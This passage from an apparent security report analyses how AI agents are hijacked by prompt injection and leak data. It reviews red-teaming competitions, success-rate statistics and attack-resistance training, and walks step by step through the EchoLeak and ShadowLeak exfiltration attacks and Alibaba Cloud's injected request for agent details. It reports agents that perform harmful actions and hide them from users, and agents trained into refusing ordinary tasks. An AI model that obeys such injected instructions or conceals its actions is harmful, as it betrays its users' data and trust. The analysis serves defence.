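**Gradual drift over a long session.** OWASP's "gradual plan injection" is an attack in which small sub-goals move an agent away from its original objective while each step still looks logical. Suppose the mail assistant exchanges forty messages with a supplier to settle a dispute. The supplier asks it to copy in a colleague, later requests the order history, and then requests the contract "for completeness". This is a hijack if the supplier planned the sequence, even though no single message would look like one, but an ordinary failure if nobody planned it and the assistant lost track of what its user wanted. Microsoft has a separate entry for the deliberate version, called session context contamination, and its testers found such attacks highly effective. Detecting them requires analysis of the whole session, which most of the systems they tested could not do.

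An agent can be hijacked while doing the kind of task its user gave it, with only the tools it would have used anyway. Suppose a user asks an agent to review changes to a program, and a comment in the code tells the agent to approve them and call them improvements. The agent has been hijacked if its aim changes from judging the code to getting it approved. Palo Alto Networks' description of ASI01 includes manipulated outputs, so it covers this case. False information is different. If a supplier's web page lists a falsely low price and the agent therefore recommends the supplier, the agent has pursued its user's goal with bad data. In practice, a sales page can both change an agent's aim and give it false information, and no definition will separate the two cleanly.

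**A side task done alongside the user's task.** In one test scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email tells the assistant to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave it out of the summary. The assistant can produce a perfectly good summary of everything else. It has not abandoned the user's task, so a definition that required this would miss the attack. Test designers deal with the problem by making two checks, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, set out formally:

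| | Agent completes the user's task | Agent does not complete the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent completes the attacker's task** | Hijacked, with a side task the user may not notice | Hijacked outright |
| **Agent does not complete the attacker's task** | Attack resisted | Attack failed, but the user has nothing to show for it |

The top row is hijacking under CAISI's rule. The bottom right-hand cell shows how test results can mislead, because an agent that stops work whenever it sees something odd will have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

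An attacker can poison an agent's memory in one session and cause harm in a later one, possibly weeks afterwards, as when a hostile email plants a note in the mail assistant's memory (OWASP's T1). This is a hijack only if the note changes the agent's goal. In OWASP's travel example, an attacker teaches a booking agent that chartered flights are free. The agent's goal is still to book travel, but it now believes something false. A note telling the mail assistant to copy all invoices to an outside address would hijack it again in every session that loads the note. Microsoft's testers often combined injection with memory poisoning, which required only one successful injection.

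Most of the tests behind published success rates give an agent a single task with a single planted instruction and check the result immediately. They measure side tasks well but barely measure drift or delayed attacks.

### CAISI's tests and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

CAISI published its first hijacking tests in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich with simulated tools for office work, travel, Slack and banking. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with an attacker's task hidden in the data. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks.

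The strongest of those existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, where the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they had not been written for. The model had not changed, so the 11% mostly reflected how old the first attacks were. A low success rate for well-known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

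In another experiment, CAISI tested five attacker tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57%, but that average gives the harmless email the same weight as the theft of a large amount of data. Rates also varied widely between tasks. Downloading and running a malicious script, which could enable many further attacks, had a high success rate, while the large data theft succeeded less often.

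CAISI then made each attack 25 times, since a model can respond differently to the same input, and the average rose from 57% to 80%. This is a smaller rise than simple probability would suggest. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

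If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in two attempts would be 1 − 0.43², or about 82%. After 25 attempts, the chance that all had failed would be less than one in a billion, but CAISI's attackers still failed about a fifth of the time.

The formula goes wrong because 57% is an average over tasks with different success rates. If, to use invented numbers, the five tasks had success rates of 95%, 90%, 70%, 30% and 0%, the average would be 57%. After 25 independent attempts, the first four tasks would be almost certain to have succeeded at least once and the last would still be at zero, so the average would be 80%, the same as CAISI's result. The same thing can happen within a task if an attack works against some user requests and never against others, because repeating an attack helps only where it has some chance of working.

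In a later test, the success rate again rose more slowly over repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single very strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts, near the predicted 38%, and to 63% with a hundred attempts, well below the predicted 99%.

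So putting a single-attempt rate into the formula doesn't reliably estimate the risk from a persistent attacker. Reporting only the single-attempt rate is also misleading, because 4.7% makes the problem sound minor when the rate after a hundred attempts is 63%. Whether an attacker gets a hundred attempts depends on the product. Sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing, though a user or a filter might notice them.

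### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan also ran a public competition with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models from nine companies. The organisers hid the models' names. After they removed duplicates, 271,588 attempts remained, of which 8,648 had succeeded, including at least one against every model.

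The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with tools such as shopping or home controls, 15 for programming agents, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant could write text in one place that an attacker might plausibly control, such as a product review or a comment in a file. The harmful action was always related to the agent's work. In one shopping scenario, a user wanted to post a five-star review, and the participant had to make the agent post a one-star review and report that it had posted five stars.

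To succeed, an attack usually had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had performed the harmful action, and a language model then checked whether the agent's reply hid that action from the user. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second.

Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The other eight models fell in between, with OpenAI's GPT-5 models towards the lower end. By type of agent, the rates were 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for programming. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded especially often in computer use, at 16.2%.

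These rates are low partly because they count drafts as attempts. Participants could try an attack, see the agent's response, and revise the attack before submitting it for judging. The overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted. The rates are also lower because the agent had to hide the harmful action from the user for an attack to succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and hid it well enough in about half of those. Its 8.5% success rate therefore understates how often it was redirected, because it excludes hijacks that the user could notice.

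Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, and real attackers would probably succeed less often. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, while a real attacker would have to guess or find out. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect some models. But an average over hundreds of participants does not measure what the best of them can do. The 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. The average also includes failed drafts, and a professional who already has a working attack will not send thousands of those.

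After the competition, the organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, never worked on Opus. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with special controls, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes. An attacker who finds a way past a strong model can probably reuse it widely, without needing to know which model a product runs on.

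The results also give little support to Perez and Ribeiro's worry about capability. Models with higher scores on a difficult science test had slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but quite different attack success rates. How a company trains its models seems to matter more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws a similar conclusion about differences between developers, and adds that in CAISI's own evaluation, DeepSeek's models were easier than leading American ones to hijack into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details.

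Put together, the published results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how far an attack success rate depends on the test:

| What the test counted for Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Replays of attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
| One very strong attack from Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% |
| At least one success in ten such attempts | 33.6% |
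| Scenarios in the competition that somebody eventually broke (13 of 37) | 35.1% |
| At least one success in a hundred benchmark attempts | 63% |

All six figures describe the same model, and a company could accurately advertise any of them. A buyer comparing two products needs to know at least which attacks the testers used, how many attempts they made, and whether the product's normal filters were on.

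### Newer models

The figures above are for models from 2025. Two earlier public competitions in Damianakis and Psounis's collection had success rates of about 2% of distinct submissions, so the low per-attempt rate in Gray Swan's contest was not unusual. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, states that Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026. It also describes a new three-week contest against agents as companies ship them. The new contest addresses one of the main weaknesses of the earlier design, which tested models without their usual protection.

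The success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, depended largely on the setting. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on. Programming was also the safest setting in the Gray Swan competition, though Dziemian and colleagues suspect this was partly because their programming scenarios resembled the models' safety training.

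Later models seem to be better. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injections clearly better than Sonnet 4.6, measured partly with a new benchmark. The competition showed the same trend within the Claude family and within Google's, where 16% of the replayed attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, these results only compare models with earlier ones, and a model with a record low rate on one benchmark may still have a high rate after a hundred attempts or against new attacks written for it. The jump from 11% to 81% that CAISI found was in a model that had also just improved on its predecessor.

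### Does training on more attacks help?

Developers often make a model more resistant by collecting successful attacks and training the model to ignore them. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported in November that agents trained on a larger collection were easier to hijack. The report is based on the study by He and colleagues, whose result is narrower than this summary suggests.

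He et al. ran two existing programs that learn to write prompt injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained fresh copies of each model on each program's attacks, using two methods. In reinforcement learning, the model acts for itself and gets a reward if it finishes the user's task without doing the attacker's. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy recorded examples of good behaviour. The researchers tested every trained model on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack it had not seen, and reported the worst of the three results.

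| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

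PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but the difference was large only in the first and was one or two tasks in the others. The two Llama-8B rows also provide little evidence about the effect of quantity, because PISmith's collection for that model was only about 7% larger (1,783 attacks against 1,671). On Qwen3-4B, where PISmith's collection was about two-thirds larger, it gave a weaker defence with one training method and a very slightly stronger one with the other.

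Even 19 hijacked tasks out of 40 is presumably an improvement on how the agents did before training. According to Zorz, the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against an untrained Qwen3-4B. The study does show that the number of successful attacks is a poor predictor of how good a defence they will produce.

The proposed explanation is that once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it keeps earning its reward by rewording that trick. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these compare wording rather than technique. RL-Hammer's developers had found that the program could satisfy these features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He et al. checked for repetition by sorting the attacks into techniques and measuring, on a scale from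 0 to 1, how well those techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.20.

The paper's own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack program an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new technique, and reached about 0.60 on the same measure. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. Attackers who kept rewriting their text over about 250 attempts per task still broke up to 4 of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. The comparison supports the idea that variety in the attacks matters, though a different model or a more skilled attacker could change these numbers.

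Training an agent to resist hijacking can also make it less useful. With no attack present, supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-4B completed from 61.86% to 49.48%, and Llama-8B's share from 40.21% to 15.46%. Part of supervised fine-tuning's advantage in the table of hijacked tasks may therefore come from agents that had become too cautious to finish some ordinary tasks. PIPETTE avoided this drop on Qwen3-4B, which completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after training.

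### Criminal use

The evidence so far comes from researchers, contestants and companies testing their own products. There is less evidence of other people trying to hijack agents. The destructive instruction planted in Amazon Q was a real attempt by an outsider, but it failed. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 prompt injections. They also cite a measurement by Google in which malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to hijack agents.

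The scan found about one injection per 100,000 addresses. An agent that opened a thousand random pages a day would meet one roughly every hundred days, and might well ignore it. Dziemian (2026), in Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that even a 0.5% success rate is a serious exposure, because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But that rate applies only to attacks, and nearly all of those inputs will be harmless.

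For a user whom an attacker has singled out, the success rate after many attempts is more relevant than averages of this kind. A thief who wants one company's contracts can email its mail assistant repeatedly instead of waiting for it to find the right web page. It is much less clear how often criminals have succeeded, because the scan and Google's figures count planted instructions, not the agents that obeyed them.

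## Data leakage, or information reaching people who should not have it

An attacker who hijacks a mail assistant probably wants information, but only OWASP's list for LLM applications has a separate entry for leaked data. The two lists for agents do not.

The gap exists partly because the two lists cover different systems. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review by a security vendor, the 2026 edition of the LLM list defines its scope as models that serve as components of an application, and that of the Top 10 for agents as models that act, with tools and a memory. Anyone building an agent needs both lists, which is easy to miss when only one has "agentic" in its title.

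The lists also sort threats by different criteria, and the agent lists mostly sort by cause. For example, Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that hidden prompts turned copilots into "silent exfiltration engines", but they file this leak under goal hijack. Sorting by cause helps a designer because each cause suggests a remedy. If data could escape through tool misuse, the designer can restrict the tool, and if it could escape through a poisoned memory, the designer can check what the agent saves. But a leak without a listed cause, such as the contract sent to the wrong customer, fits no category.

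Sorting by outcome covers every leak, and it helps an investigator who knows that a contract leaked but not how. It is less useful to a designer, because leaks have little in common except their outcome. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, the entry in the previous edition, covers health records, passwords, legal documents and a company's own algorithms. Its remedies include masking personal details before training, limiting access to data, adding statistical noise, and teaching users not to type in secrets. It also suggests telling the model what not to reveal, but warns that the model may not comply. None of these measures limits whom an agent can write to, which is probably the first thing the mail assistant's designer would have to decide.

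OWASP took a third approach in a guide dated 17 March 2026, which follows data through a system from training to final output (OWASP, 2026). OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* lists the titles of the guide's 21 entries. Several cover separate routes for leakage, including exchanges between tools, leaks between conversations, and monitoring logs that record too much. Others cover problems other than leakage, such as poisoned data and failures of availability. A designer who wants complete coverage from OWASP must therefore reconcile three documents.

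### Four kinds of leak

Most agent leaks fall into four kinds, which need different defences. They differ in what information escapes and whether there is an attacker. The right-hand column gives the OWASP entry with the closest title.

| Kind of leak | Attacker needed? | What it could mean for the mail assistant | Nearest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | Yes | A hostile email gets the assistant to send a contract to a stranger | Tool, plugin and agent data exchange risks |
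| Oversharing | No | A reply about delivery dates mentions another customer's discount | Over-broad context windows and prompt over-sharing |
| Carry-over | No | A note saved during one customer's dispute turns up in a reply to another customer | Cross-context and multi-user conversation bleed |
| Capability disclosure | No, but attackers benefit | The assistant tells a stranger which tools it has and when it needs approval | Hidden context exposure, in the 2026 LLM list |

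Oversharing usually starts before the model writes anything. *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026), by SecureFlag, which trains programmers in security, traces such risks to coding mistakes and to design decisions, such as how much context a model gets and which permissions an agent has. The mail assistant's file search might, for example, return a whole customer spreadsheet when the question was about one delivery. Every row would then be in the prompt, and only the model's judgement would keep the other rows out of the reply. If the search returned only the relevant row, the model could not reveal the others.

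Carry-over happens when information remains available after the task it was needed for. The prompt history and the long-term notes both make this possible, and a product that serves many people from shared storage can also mix up their data. OWASP's 2025 entry includes a case in which one user receives another's personal data. A talk at the security conference OWASP Global AppSec USA (2026) lists several ways this can happen in a single product: a user switches files mid-conversation, the search covers more documents than intended, or the history continues after the conversation has moved on to different data. Standard access-control tests may miss these leaks because they check whether a certain user can open a certain file, while the leak may be an answer that combines permitted and forbidden information. The speaker proposes testing whole conversations instead, including what happens when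 someone's role changes partway through. For example, if the mail assistant's user loses access to the legal team's folder on Monday, a summary of its contents that the assistant saved the Friday before is still in its notes.

Some leaks around agents fit none of these kinds. Microsoft reports that in the first week after the launch of the open-source agent software OpenClaw, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords and access keys. Installations that anyone on the internet can reach are a familiar server administration problem, and they can leak data even when the model does nothing.

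### Leaking the agent's own workings

Capability disclosure, one of the categories Microsoft added in 2026, can happen when somebody asks the agent about itself or through an injected instruction. Microsoft considers a leaked prompt mostly an embarrassment in an ordinary chatbot, but in an agent the same leak gives an attacker a list of targets.

Suppose the mail assistant's developer lets it send replies to known customers about opening hours without approval. If a stranger asks the assistant how it decides what needs approval and it answers honestly, the stranger learns to pose as a known customer and put the request in a message about opening hours. The answer gives the stranger some of the inside knowledge that contestants had in the Gray Swan competition and that real attackers usually lack, even though no private data has leaked yet.

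OWASP's list for LLM applications made a similar change in August 2026. The entry for leaks of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, became "hidden context exposure" and now also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to assume that "hidden context is discoverable" and to keep secrets out of it. The advice is sound for passwords, which a tool can hold without the model seeing them, but harder to follow for tool descriptions, which the model needs in order to work. An approval rule should therefore still protect the user when the attacker knows it. In the example, the developer could have the harness check the sender's address against the customer list and send only a fixed text, so the stranger would gain little from the honest answer.

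### When every access was authorised

Infosecurity Magazine describes sensitive information disclosure in OWASP's 2026 list as the exposure of confidential data "through an unauthorized channel". That wording fits a stolen contract better than a leak in which the assistant had permission to read the data and use the send tool, and had a legitimate person to write to.

Suppose the user is a manager, and an employee called Tom has written to ask for leave because he starts chemotherapy on Thursday. The next day a colleague asks the manager whether Tom can finish a report by Friday. The assistant searches the inbox and drafts a reply saying that he can't, because he starts chemotherapy on Thursday. The reply is true and answers the question, and the busy manager clicks "approve". Most people would say that this violates Tom's privacy, even though nobody has broken into anything.

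In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on the setting in which people share information, such as a hospital, a workplace or a friendship. In her account, each setting has norms about which flows of information are appropriate, and a flow that breaks those norms violates privacy. Describing a flow requires five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it passes. Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle, and examples include "in confidence" and "because the law requires it".

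| | Tom's email | The assistant's draft | A better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| About | Tom | Tom | Tom |
| Sender | Tom | The manager, through the assistant | The manager, through the assistant |
| Recipient | The manager | A colleague | A colleague |
| Type of information | Illness, treatment and dates of absence | Treatment and its date | Unavailable on Friday |
| Condition | In confidence, to arrange leave | None | What the colleague needs to plan the work |

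The draft changes the recipient and drops the condition. The better reply goes to the same recipient as the draft but gives a different type of information, and it answers the colleague's question just as well. If Tom had asked the manager to tell the team, the original draft would have been fine. So whether the same sentence to the same person is a leak can depend on a condition that may appear in only one email, or in none.

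This gives a workable definition of a leak when every access was authorised: information has flowed in a way that breaks the norms under which somebody shared it. The definition also covers simpler cases, such as a contract sent to a thief or to another customer with the same surname, because no norm allows either. File permissions can't prevent all such leaks, because they determine whether the assistant may read Tom's email but not where the contents go next. OWASP's guide to agents describes the technical version of this problem, in which every tool enforces its own restrictions but the agent fetches sensitive data with one tool and then puts it into a response.

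One difficulty with the account is that norms differ between workplaces and countries, and even people in the same office can disagree about whether colleagues should know why somebody is away. Norms for agents are also unsettled. Tom may have been happy for the manager to read his email but not for software to summarise it and keep a note. Nissenbaum allows that a new kind of information flow can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norms did, which is reasonable but hard to turn into a rule developers can program. The theory was also made for personal information. A price list is not about a person, although a confidentiality clause can serve as the transmission principle. Tool descriptions fit even less well, because the objection to revealing them is that they help attackers.

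### Testing agents for discretion

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses Nissenbaum's theory to test whether agents leak private information. It starts with 493 privacy norms, each written as an information flow with the five parts that the theory names. It expands each norm into a short story and then into a record of an agent at work, which contains a user's request and the messages and calendar entries the agent has read. The model under test produces the final action, such as an email, and a second model judges whether that action reveals the sensitive fact. Even with instructions to respect privacy, GPT-4 leaked in 25.68% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%.

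The models did better when the researchers asked them directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable. They could often identify the norm in a question and then break it in an email, which is a serious problem for companies that test discretion by questionnaire. The 25.68% leak rate comes from a test in which every case contained a secret and a reason to mention it. A mail assistant that mostly confirms delivery dates would leak in a much smaller share of its messages.

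*AgentDAM*, by Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues (2025), moved the test to working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for sharing code. The agent gets a task and background text that mixes useful facts with private ones the task does not require. Entering any of those private facts into the website counts as a leak. This standard, called data minimisation, is simpler to apply than contextual integrity because the tester only has to decide what the task needed. It is also cruder, because it allows the agent to share a fact the task needs even if the person it concerns would not want it passed on. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude all used private information unnecessarily, and extra instructions in the prompt reduced the leaks.

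Neither test gives the agent a long memory. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) does, using invented users with more than a hundred remembered facts each. The same fact can be essential for one task and inappropriate for another. A user's health condition, for example, belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord. Some leading models revealed up to 69% of the facts they should have kept back. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% on a single task, but it rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The model revealed different facts on different runs, so a test that runs each task once will miss many of them. Telling models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

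These rates are for models from 2025 or earlier and may not hold for newer ones. The finding about memory will probably hold for longer, because an agent that remembers more and does more tasks has more chances to mention the wrong thing. The tests also leave out the user who reads the draft. In Tom's case, a careful manager would have prevented the leak by deleting one word.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

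Exfiltration is easier to predict than oversharing because an attacker needs certain conditions. A designer can check whether an agent has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. If it does, anyone who gets text in front of the agent may be able to steal that data, and the designer should assume that an injection will eventually work.

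A designer can block this route by removing any one of the three conditions. The mail assistant could be limited to reading messages from inside the company, which would exclude most malicious text but also every message from a customer. Removing the file search would not be enough, because the inbox is also private. The remaining option is to let the assistant write only drafts that the user alone can see and send. Each change makes the assistant less useful, which is presumably why so many products keep all three conditions.

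Meta's "Rule of Two" lets an agent run unsupervised with any two of three similar properties. Meta's properties also cover access to sensitive systems and the power to change things, so the rule addresses damage as well as data theft. For example, an agent might read suppliers' web pages and adjust orders in a company's stock system, but be unable to write to anyone outside. It passes Willison's test because it cannot send data out, but it fails Meta's because it can change things in a sensitive system, and an injected instruction could make it place a very large order.

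Both tests miss leaks that happen without an attacker. The draft about Tom required no malicious text, and an assistant that only handled messages within the company would have written it too. Information can also carry over from one customer to another without malicious text. The tests also don't reflect how much data an agent could leak, so a calendar assistant and an assistant with access to all the company's contracts get the same three answers.

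Memory creates another gap if a designer applies the tests to one session at a time. On Monday the assistant might summarise strangers' emails, with no access to files, and save a note. On Tuesday it might search files and write to customers, with no strangers' emails in the prompt except whatever ended up in the note. Each session has only two of the three properties, but together they have all three. Meta's rule also permits all three under supervision, which helps only to the extent that the supervisor pays attention.

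### EchoLeak

The third condition, a way to send data out, is the hardest to recognise in practice. The best-documented example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

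Copilot works by retrieval. When an employee asks a question, software searches the material that the employee can open, puts the most relevant passages into the prompt, and has the model answer from them. An outsider can't ask Copilot anything, but can send the employee an email, which then becomes part of the searchable material. The attack went through these stages:

1. The attacker sent an email with instructions written as if for its human reader. Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injections, and the email got past it because it never mentioned an assistant. The email was long and touched on many workplace topics, so that a search on any of them might return it.
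2. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question. The search retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents, and both went into the prompt.
3. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information it could see, and wrote it into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but the filter did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
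4. The address was marked as a picture, so the employee's browser tried to load it without waiting for a click. A browser rule allowed pictures only from approved sites. One of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and through it the data reached the attacker's server.

The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

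The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot could not send email by itself. A designer checking which of its tools could communicate with outsiders would have found none and concluded that only two of Willison's three conditions applied. But data could leave through the page that displayed Copilot's answer. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 LLM list now mentions displays that automatically fetch outside material as a route for stolen data, but lists them under improper output handling, the lowest-ranked of its ten entries.

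Ravia writes that the attack could have taken anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any documents retrieved for the question. But Copilot could retrieve only what the employee was allowed to open, so a single successful email would not have exposed the whole company, and an attacker would have gained much more from an executive's account than from a trainee's.

Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked, but this is only partly reassuring because a victim would have had little reason to notice and report anything.

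Ravia calls EchoLeak the first attack of its kind on a major AI application, and Reddy and Gujral write that earlier prompt injections were largely considered theoretical. Willison (2025), however, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These views conflict less than they seem to. Researchers had already shown how to make a model hide data in a link, but according to Ravia, the earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or could take only certain data, while EchoLeak needed an email and an ordinary question.

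Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for the central step, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares this to an old problem in operating systems, where a user without privileges gets a privileged program to open files for them. The term is useful because software might be able to detect when an outside message causes the model to use internal data. But a customer's question about a delivery date does that too, and answering such questions is the mail assistant's job. Whether a lookup is a violation depends on whether "deal with this morning's mail" counts as consent to it, a question that has to be answered separately for the delivery date and the contract. Aim sells protection against scope violations, so it benefits if the idea is widely adopted.

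Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal documents in the prompt, for example by marking it and telling the model never to follow instructions inside the marks. The model can still ignore this instruction, just as it can ignore the role markers in a chat. Keeping outside email out of the prompt would be more reliable, and they report that Microsoft introduced options to restrict the use of such email. An assistant restricted this way would be safer but could no longer answer questions about customers' emails.

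A related attack, ShadowLeak, used an email with invisible text against ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The agent visited the attacker's web address with the stolen data attached. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and the fix followed in early August. As with EchoLeak, there was no public evidence of victims. A company could have looked for EchoLeak's unusual image requests on its own machines, but it would have depended on the provider's logs to detect ShadowLeak.

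### Alibaba Cloud's questions for visiting agents

In a case from the first week of December 2026, the request for data came from a company that the user had chosen to deal with, so it was less clearly theft than these attacks. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer in China was using an agent to run routine queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began to return a long English text instead of the expected answer, with instructions for the agent to send back the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the public IP address, the agent's name and model, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions, limits and permitted tools.

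The developer sent nothing, and there is no sign that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said that a high rate of calls from an agent had triggered a security measure meant to distinguish abuse from normal use, and that it would use the details only for security. This explanation is incomplete, because the developer also got the text after a single request, as long as the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. An hour of heavy use may have caused the developer's account or machine to be flagged, but nobody outside the company knows.

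The text used indirect prompt injection, since it arrived as the result of a tool call and asked the agent to do something its user had not requested. It attempted two kinds of leak, seeking both personal details and the agent's instructions and tools. The purpose may have been legitimate, as companies that run online services routinely collect technical details to detect abuse. Some of what Alibaba Cloud asked for, such as the IP address a request comes from, is visible to any server anyway.

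Contextual integrity helps separate the information a cloud service normally receives from the information it does not. A customer who queries the service expects the company to see the account, the address and the pattern of requests, but not the location of a project's code or the wording of an agent's instructions. The developer noted that the queries required none of the requested details. The way the details would have been obtained is also wrong. A company that wants them can ask the customer, who can refuse or close the account. Alibaba Cloud instead asked software that might have answered without the customer knowing. If an agent had complied, that would have been a leak even if Alibaba Cloud had used the data exactly as promised.

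The case also widens what a designer should count as untrusted in Willison's test and Meta's. The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid security certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. The Hacker News observes that a valid certificate shows where a response came from, but the instructions inside may still be unsafe to follow. A designer who distrusted strangers' emails but trusted a paid supplier's official tools would have let this text reach the agent. Alibaba Cloud has since said that it will take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and will no longer send them as prompts.

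## Human over-trust, or believing and approving too readily

Several of the safeguards described so far depend on a person. Meta's Rule of Two lets an agent combine all three risky properties if somebody supervises it, and the mail assistant sends nothing until its user clicks "approve". Neither safeguard helps much if the person believes whatever the agent displays. OWASP now lists this over-trust as a threat to agents, although researchers began studying it decades ago in aircraft cockpits and control rooms.

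### Trust, reliance and automation bias

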